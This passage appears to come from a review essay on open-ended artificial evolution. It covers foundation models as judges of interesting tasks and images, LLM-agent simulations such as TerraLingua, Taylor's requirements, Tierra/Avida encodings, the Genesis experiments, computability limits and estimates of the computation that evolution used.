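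A longer run produced 200 tasks without any training, assuming that the robot could learn them all. Faldor and colleagues found that the tasks became less varied if they removed either the archive or the requests for interesting tasks. They also extended Enhanced POET's count of new, solvable courses by asking a foundation model whether each new task was interesting. This count was still rising when the runs with training ended, but it is partly circular, since a model of the same kind had chosen the tasks for being interesting. The result on variety is better evidence because it didn't depend on a model's judgment of what is interesting.

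### Models in place of Picbreeder's visitors

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people more directly. The researchers rebuilt Picbreeder and put Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, in the visitors' place without giving it a goal. In each session, the model could start afresh or continue from a published image. It then chose parents from 15 images at a time for 20 generations and published one result. Each run had 2,000 sessions, and they compared the outcome with the images that people had published.

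| Who chose the images | Match to 1,824 everyday objects | Visual variety | Variety of written descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| Gemini, standard settings | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Gemini with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |

With standard settings, Gemini's images were more recognisable than random ones but hardly more varied. Earle and colleagues describe a "stubborn favoritism", in which the model kept returning to the same few images. Without access to its previous step, it published duplicates. When it was given its last ten steps, several runs filled up with near-identical soda cans seen from above. Replacing a quarter of its choices with random ones increased variety but made the images somewhat less sharp. A newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, did worse than its predecessor.

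People also took larger steps between images than Gemini did. One of their lines went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car. Gemini reached a similar car through an abstract bird, a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament.

Giving the model one of 1,000 invented personalities at the start of each session produced the best results. This setting even scored higher than people on the variety of descriptions. But 10 to 20% of the images in these runs were grey, noisy patterns that hardly appeared under other settings. Earle and colleagues suspect that they work like adversarial images, in which a network confidently recognises something where people see only noise. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the descriptions used for the score, so an image that misled it during judging could mislead it again when it wrote the description.

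### Taste, familiarity and loopholes

A foundation model learns its taste from humans, and critics can object that this makes it a poor judge of "life as it could be". Supporters can answer that Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness relative to an observer, so every judgement of this kind depends on who is observing. Kumar and colleagues openly use the model as a stand-in for a human observer.

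That is a good answer if the aim is a world people want to watch, but it doesn't help much with a rule meant to cover self-copying programs, because ASAL works only on what a simulator can display as an image. A picture of a computer's memory can show that something has spread, but not what the code does.

An AI model used in place of a human judge may also process images differently from people. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) investigates why paintings by people and by AI systems fall into separate regions of CLIP's embedding space. It questions the common assumption that such models extract roughly the same visual information as people.

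The best evidence for AI judges is in *How LLMs See Creativity* (2026), which found that general-purpose models can match human ratings of visual creativity without special training. Agreement varied, however, and the correlation between GPT-5.4 Mini's ratings of sketches and human ratings was only 0.29. The models also rated AI-generated images above human sketches on average, apparently because they marked down plain line drawings, although they were told to judge originality and not technical skill. A bias against plain things could hinder artificial evolution, because the first version of a new ability is usually crude.

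Another worry is that a model will favour whatever resembles its training data. Faldor and colleagues reply that tasks resembling that data would still be useful, that they searched online and did not find the same environments, and that a judge shown a growing archive might generalise well beyond human data. The bridge that combined gaps with moving segments gives their argument some support, because a combination of familiar parts can be new. But none of these experiments tested whether a model would recognise the value of something with no counterpart in human writing or pictures, which a universal criterion would eventually have to do.

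Zhang and colleagues expect, by Goodhart's law, that a system that optimises against any model will expose its flaws. They propose retraining the judge on new human ratings as often as necessary. This would probably help, but a judge that needs retraining fails the test of no retuning.

### A world with the judge outside

Evolution can't exploit an AI judge whose judgments don't affect which creatures reproduce. *TerraLingua* (2026) uses models to analyse a simulated world without letting the analysis affect it. Twenty agents, each controlled by a DeepSeek language model, start on a 50 by 50 grid. They find food, exchange messages, and can give one another energy or steal it. An agent dies when its energy runs out or after 100 time steps. An agent with enough energy can produce offspring, which inherit its personality traits with small random changes. Selection is implicit, and the agents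 choose their own goals.

Agents can also leave written notes, which others can read, edit, carry or destroy. The language model never changes, so notes are the main way knowledge outlasts the agents that produced it. After each run, Anthropic's Claude models rate the novelty of every note from 0 to 5 against all earlier notes in the run. They also trace which earlier notes influenced each one, producing a family tree. Each note's complexity score combines how rare its words are, how poorly it compresses, how poorly a language model predicts it and how deeply its sentences nest.

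In the standard condition, food was scarce, notes cost nothing and the prompt gave only minimal encouragement. The researchers ran this and seven variations five times each, for up to 3,000 steps. This table shows four of the eight conditions:

| Condition | Average duration in steps | Notes per agent | Highly novel notes | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.31 | 0.21% | 0.68 |
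| Prompt encouraged creativity | 108 | 9.62 | 0.19% | 0.73 |
| Plentiful food and longer memory | 419 | 3.70 | 1.06% | 0.63 |
| Agents could not see existing notes | 2,251 | 3.29 | 0.12% | 0.60 |

Agents whose prompt encouraged creativity wrote notes, neglected food and offspring, and soon died out. Without any encouragement, populations lasted almost as long as in the standard condition but wrote less than half as many notes per agent. A longer memory alone cut the average duration to 755 steps. The remaining variations removed the personality traits or took 10 units of energy from an agent for each note it wrote.

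*TerraLingua* concludes that novelty did not accumulate when notes did not build on earlier ones. Worlds with plentiful food had about five times the standard share of highly novel notes, but their notes were simpler, and their longest chains of notes building on notes averaged 102, compared with 175 in the standard worlds. Charging for notes also led to many novel notes and low complexity.

The difference in duration weakens this conclusion, since worlds with plentiful food lasted only a quarter as long. Because the models compared each note with all earlier ones, a short run naturally has a larger share of novel notes, while a long run gives chains more time to grow. Per time step, the longest chains grew more than twice as fast where food was plentiful. The most complex notes came from worlds that lasted about 108 steps, so complexity did not depend on a long history.

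The worlds where agents could not see notes are a better comparison, because they lasted longest and still produced some of the simplest notes. Their setup almost guaranteed short chains, since agents could hardly build on notes they couldn't read.

Late in one *TerraLingua* run, an agent wrote a note ordering all agents to report to a particular square. Others answered with manifestos for independence, and an agent later threatened to destroy any unauthorised collaboration. Agents in another run set up a "Collaboration Wiki". The language model that runs the agents had already learned about orders, manifestos and wikis from human text. *TerraLingua* keeps human taste out of the selection rule, but human taste still enters through the language model.

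*OpenLife* (2026) moves agents of this kind from the simulated grid to the open world and guides them with written language instead of a numerical reward. It reports that the agents rewrote their own identities and formed social ties, but presents the system only as a proof of concept. Like *TerraLingua*, it starts with agents that can already read and write, so neither system tests whether selection could have produced such agents.

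## Is the selection criterion really the main obstacle?

Most proposals so far try to keep evolution going by changing who gets to reproduce. Some researchers instead think runs stall because the simulated world is too simple, mutations break the genetic code, or the runs are far too small. If so, runs with a better selection rule would stall in the same places.

Stephen Wolfram holds a strong version of this view, arguing in *Foundations of Biological Evolution* that the "dominant force" in simple models of evolution is computational irreducibility, not selection by fitness functions. A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it does is to run it step by step. Many very simple rules behave this way and produce elaborate patterns that nobody designed. *Endless Forms Most Beautiful and Most Wonderful* (Wolfram, 2026) calls these patterns the "raw material" on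 which adaptive evolution acts. Selection still plays a part, since even the Wolfram Institute's growing patterns evolved under selection for longer lifetimes.

### Taylor's five requirements

Taylor's five requirements for open-ended evolution give a more detailed diagnosis, and only the last concerns selection pressure:

1. Individuals reproduce robustly, so they usually survive long enough to have offspring.
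2. The medium allows a practically unlimited variety of individuals and interactions.
3. Individuals can produce offspring more complex than themselves, alone or jointly.
4. Mutations often lead from one viable individual to another that is about as fit or fitter.
5. Some drive keeps pushing the population into new states.

Von Neumann's self-copying machines meet the third requirement but fail the first, because they can't repair themselves and a neighbour can easily wreck them. Tierra and Avida prevent such damage by stopping programs from overwriting one another. But this protection also isolates the programs, so they put less pressure on one another. Making the medium safer can therefore weaken the drive.

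On the second requirement, Taylor objects that systems such as Avida, PolyWorld and Geb evolve only better ways to process information. Some of the most important steps in the history of life were new senses and new ways of acting on the world. A simulated bug can't evolve hearing if its world contains no sound, whatever the selection rule favours.

Turney (2020), in *Symbiosis Promotes Fitness Improvements in the Game of Life*, tested joint reproduction while keeping the contest for survival the same. The organisms are starting patterns for a two-player version of the Game of Life, and the winner is the pattern whose number of living cells grows more. Turney added four ways of reproducing, one at a time: copying at a fixed size, copying with changes in size, sexual reproduction, and fusion. Fusion places two patterns side by side, and they reproduce as a unit from then on. A small amount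 of fusion significantly raised the population's fitness.

### Brittle and evolvable encodings

The fourth requirement is about evolvability, a population's capacity to produce useful heritable variation. Evolvability depends heavily on the encoding, the way a genotype represents an organism.

Suppose a program in ordinary machine code has a loop that starts at instruction 40 and ends with a jump back to 40. If a mutation inserts a harmless instruction earlier in the program, the loop starts at 41 but the jump still goes to 40, so the program may fail. Tierra's jumps look for patterns instead of addresses, so the loop would still work after moving.

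*The Genetic Language* (Ray, 1995) describes two further precautions. Tierra's processor skips invalid instructions instead of crashing. The language also has no numbers inside its instructions, which is why 32 instructions are enough. A machine code with 32-bit instructions has more than four billion possible instructions, whereas living cells use 64 three-letter "words" to specify 20 amino acids. Ray suspected that randomly swapping one instruction for another is more likely to produce something meaningful when the instruction set is small, but had no data to support this. Ray had tried only one language, so the fact that it evolved did not show which features had helped. Three more languages differed in how well they evolved, and Ray still could not explain why.

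C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017) later ran a cleaner test in Avida. In *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, they checked all 209 billion programs of eight instructions and found 914 that could copy themselves, about one in 228 million. No program of seven instructions can. They then evolved ten populations from each of the 914, using the same rewards for nine logic functions as Lenski and colleagues.

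The 914 replicators fall into two groups, each with its own characteristic pairs of instructions. Only the larger group, about three quarters of the total, ever evolved a logic function. Its members also grew longer genomes, which gave them more room for new code. *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators* (LaBar, Hintze and Adami, 2015), an earlier study of randomly assembled replicators, had traced such differences to the machinery each kind uses to copy itself. A designer who happened to start with an ancestor from the smaller group could have adjusted the rewards for a long time without discovering that the ancestor was the problem.

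Two encodings can differ even if they produce the same phenotype. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared the network that Picbreeder visitors had bred to draw the skull with one that conventional training had taught to draw the same picture. Each unit in these networks responds to every point of the image, so they could draw its activity as a picture. The bred network was largely orderly, and varying its connections changed the image in more meaningful ways. The trained network had split single concepts into pieces and tangled unrelated ones together. They compare the trained network to "spaghetti code", which works but is hard to modify.

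This comparison suggests that encoding and selection are hard to separate. Picbreeder's visitors had no fixed target, which may be part of why their network stayed orderly, though the two networks also differed in how they grew. A selection rule can apparently improve or damage the encoding that later generations inherit.

Open-ended breeding may not be the only way to get an orderly network. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained one network to compress another's internal activity, and penalised the other for activity that did not compress well. The image networks trained this way became visibly more regular. In a separate test on arithmetic, the penalty cut the training needed to learn the general rule to about a twelfth. Neither experiment bred a population, so they don't show that evolution would benefit. The penalty is also added to the training goal, which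 again mixes the encoding with the criterion.

### Genesis

Sharma's Genesis experiments change one thing at a time to find the missing ingredient. In the basic version, 512 agents live on a 128 by 128 grid where two chemicals spread and react. Each agent senses its own energy and the chemicals in its own and neighbouring cells. It can move, release a chemical or do nothing.

The program gives each genome a score that rises with its length. The main term is 0.005 × L^1.5, where L is the length, which comes to 5 for a genome of 100 units and 40 for one of 400. The program rejects any offspring whose score exceeds a limit. A controller adjusts how strict the limits are, aiming to keep 70 to 90% of the population viable. An "artificial immune system" stores unusual genotypes, cuts back lineages that take over, and puts stored genotypes back when the population becomes too uniform.

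In the first experiment, Sharma reduced the weight of an energy-based score to zero over 2,000 generations. A run counted as active if, typically, at least a tenth of genetic changes lasted more than 500 generations. Seven of the twelve runs were active. With so few runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 83%. Genesis still did significantly better than random search, fixed limits, novelty search and MAP-Elites. When Sharma removed either the controller or the immune system, more than 90% of runs failed.

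Sharma calls a run "open-ended" only if the complexity of its behaviour keeps rising. None of the seven successful runs met this definition. Their complexity, which Sharma estimated by compressing records of behaviour, levelled off between 140 and 155.

It is doubtful that selection by a designer's standards had really ended. Genesis chooses survivors by Pareto dominance, in which one agent beats another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Sharma uses three measures, shown here with invented numbers:

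| Agent | Energy efficiency | Resources gathered | Stability of interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 1 |

A dominates B, but neither A nor C dominates the other, so selection favours A and C. The program uses the three numbers to pick survivors without adding them into one score, so it still selects explicitly for three goals that the designer chose. The immune system resembles novelty search, with an archive and a measure of distance between behaviours. The seven runs are therefore good evidence that evolution can continue without a single score, but not that it can continue without explicit selection.

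Reintroducing old genotypes may also inflate the activity measure by helping old mutations pass the 500-generation mark. Channon's objection to persistence filters applies here too, since a mutation can persist by luck.

The second experiment tested whether organisms that alter their surroundings can raise complexity past the ceiling. Agents could release a lasting chemical around themselves for 0.05 units of energy. In a sham version, they spent the energy but the program did not add the chemical. Sharma ran each version ten times for 50,000 generations. The chemical built up only in the real version, but complexity did not grow in either, and the agents' action sequences were equally complex in both.

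The sham control usefully separates the effect of the chemical from the burden of making it. But *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* lists only the two original chemicals and the agent's own energy as things an agent can sense. If agents could not sense the new chemical, they had little chance of responding to it. Chromaria's creatures likewise stopped spreading when they could not see one another.

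For the third experiment, Sharma replaced the fixed genetic alphabet with a small network that generates the agent's behaviour and can grow by mutation, much like the networks that generate Picbreeder's images. The program also grouped similar agents into species, to protect new kinds of network from established ones. The first check ran two random seeds, or starting points, for 500 generations, and a later one ran four seeds for 5,000. Genome complexity and the number of species now differed between the real and sham versions. This is the most encouraging result of the series, but four seeds are too few to establish it. The protection relies on "fitness sharing", which normally divides an individual's score among its species, so it is unclear what a system without fitness would divide.

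A further version evolved the environments too. Its networks grew from about 52 units to 467, and Sharma tested on a single seed whether the growth was useful:

- The variety of the agents' actions rose from 0.073 to 0.301 on an entropy scale. For an agent with two actions, that is the difference between doing the same thing about 99% and about 91% of the time.
- With networks capped at 52 units, variety stayed below 0.08 and the number of species fell to 3, compared with 12.
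- Performance held up until Sharma had removed 80% of the connections, then collapsed at 90%.

Sharma takes the last result as a sign that the computation is spread across the network. It could equally mean that most of the connections were unnecessary.

Sharma suspects that the fixed physics causes the ceiling. She or he next plans to evolve 100 worlds with different rates of diffusion, decay and energy supply, and to let worlds reproduce in proportion to the complexity they sustain. This changes the medium, as proponents of the rival diagnosis recommend, but it also gives the worlds a fitness function.

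### Limits from computability

Some limits on open-ended evolution apply under any selection rule. A deterministic program with finite memory has a finite number of states, so it must eventually return to an earlier one and repeat everything that followed. A row of 10 cells, each on or off, has 1,024 states, so it must start repeating within 1,024 steps.

A finite, deterministic system left to itself must eventually repeat its states, so Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation*, look for open-endedness only in a part of a system that interacts with the rest. They let the rules for small rows of cells change over time. Rules that depended on the row's own state did best, and only these kept working as the rows grew. Repetition hardly limits real simulators, because a row of just 300 cells already has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states.

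Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2018), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, allowed unlimited memory and still found a limit. The rules, the starting state and t are enough to specify a deterministic program's state at step t. The rules and the starting state don't change, so only the description of t can grow. It takes roughly log₂ t bits, or 20 bits for step one million and 30 for step one billion.

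Random strings are the most complex by this count, so they turned to measures such as "sophistication", which leaves out the random part of a description and counts only its structure. They call an organism adapted if a short program can compute the environment from the organism's state. For example, the program might compute the location of food from the organism's genes.

Their main theorem is that if a system keeps becoming adapted to a changing environment while its complexity rises without large drops, no algorithm can list the times at which it is adapted. If one could, the algorithm and a number i would together describe the i-th adapted state. The algorithm has a fixed length and most numbers add no structure, so the structure in the adapted states would hardly grow. At infinitely many of them, it could grow no faster than log log i, which rises only from 4.3 to 5.3 as i goes from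 a million to a trillion.

This seems to rule out any test a computer can apply, because running the program and recording when organisms pass produces such a list. It would also rule out implicit selection, because anyone can run a deterministic world and see what is alive.

The conclusion depends on several assumptions. The system must be deterministic, so the conclusion does not cover a world that takes in data or truly random numbers from outside. The system must also have infinitely many possible states, which no real computer has. The ban on large drops is demanding too, since the history of life includes mass extinctions, but without it a program that prints every string in order would count as open-ended.

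The choice of complexity measure may matter most. The theorem covers three measures, but not yet Charles Bennett's original logical depth, which counts the computing time needed to produce something from a nearly minimal description. Evolution may work this way, with a short description taking a very long time to develop into something intricate. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues conjecture that the limit holds for every adequate measure, but acknowledge that Bennett's procedure for generating deep strings challenges this.

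López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, looked for related effects in networks of on-off switches. Ordinary deterministic networks scored close to zero for sustained novelty because they settled into a single cycle. Some networks did better when they switched between sets of rules or allowed contradictory rules. These changes also added randomness, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of undecidability. None of the theory explains why artificial evolution stalls so early, since Tierra's creatures stopped improving long before any mathematical limit mattered.

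### How much computation did evolution use?

Natural evolution had far more resources than any simulation. The researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated that the nervous systems of all animals since the first neurons performed about 10⁴¹ operations, based on 10²⁵ operations per second for about 10¹⁶ seconds, or 300 million years. A computer performing 10²¹ operations per second would need about three trillion years to do as many.

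Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, made a rough check by asking how much computation the sunlight reaching the Earth could have powered. Ahuja and Schmidt also list higher estimates for a designer who has to simulate the environment:

| What the estimate covers | Operations |
|---|---|
| Nervous systems of all animals (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ |
| All sunlight, used as efficiently as the human body uses energy | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |
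| All sunlight, used as efficiently as the human brain uses energy | 6 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Simulating the whole Earth, estimated from energy | 10⁴⁵ |
| Simulating the whole Earth, molecule by molecule | 10⁶⁰ |

Even the history of life on Earth may be a misleading guide to how much computation is needed. *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) points out that observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their planet, however unlikely that was. If it evolves on only one suitable planet in a million, a designer should expect to need about a million times the computation of one planet's history. Ahuja and Schmidt's list includes a correction of up to that size, which would raise Cotra's figure to as much as 10⁴⁷.

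A designer could also need much less computation. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence, and a simulation can start with ready-made neural networks and leave out most of the world. Cotra treats the 10⁴¹ estimate as an upper limit for these reasons.

In *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution*, Winfield gives two very different estimates of the energy it took to evolve humans. Counting only our direct ancestors' populations gives about 8,000 exajoules, roughly 15 years of humanity's energy use at the 2010 rate, although Winfield's own inputs multiply out to about 800. Counting all the energy that photosynthesis ever captured gives 5.7 trillion exajoules. The true figure depends on how much of the living world human evolution required, which Winfield thinks nobody can know because species and their surroundings shaped one another throughout.

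Winfield estimates the energy needed for artificial evolution by multiplying the number of generations, the population size and the energy needed to test one creature. Evolving a simple robot controller with about 100 artificial neurons takes 1,000 generations of 100 robots at 90 joules each, or 9 million joules. Testing a creature with as many connections as a human brain could take 10 to 1,000 billion times as much energy. Winfield expects that estimate to be too low, because complex creatures take longer to test and have to evolve alongside ecosystems.

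These figures make it unsurprising that small simulations have not produced intelligent agents, but they are weaker evidence that more computing power alone would help. A larger population did not help Cicala and colleagues' programs with arithmetic, and the complexity of Geb's agents grew only slowly with the size of their world.

### Rich worlds also stall

Taylor argues that a system meeting the first four requirements still needs a continuing drive. Several experiments support this. JaxLife's agents used their programmable robots for little besides farming, and Chromaria's creatures lost the ability to plant themselves once nothing required it. The groups in Hash Chemistry keep getting larger but can't do anything new.

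According to Taylor, a lasting drive requires a fitness landscape that keeps changing. In nature, other evolving organisms change it by competing directly or by altering the surroundings. The medium determines whether they can do this, so improving the medium is partly a way of improving selection.

Avida provides the most direct comparison. Lenski and colleagues changed the rewards while keeping the same ancestor, and C G and colleagues changed the ancestor while keeping the same rewards. Either change could stop complex functions from evolving, so either experiment alone would have suggested that a single factor was the main obstacle. A designer whose system has stalled can't tell from the stall whether the rewards or the ancestor is at fault, but can repeat both experiments.
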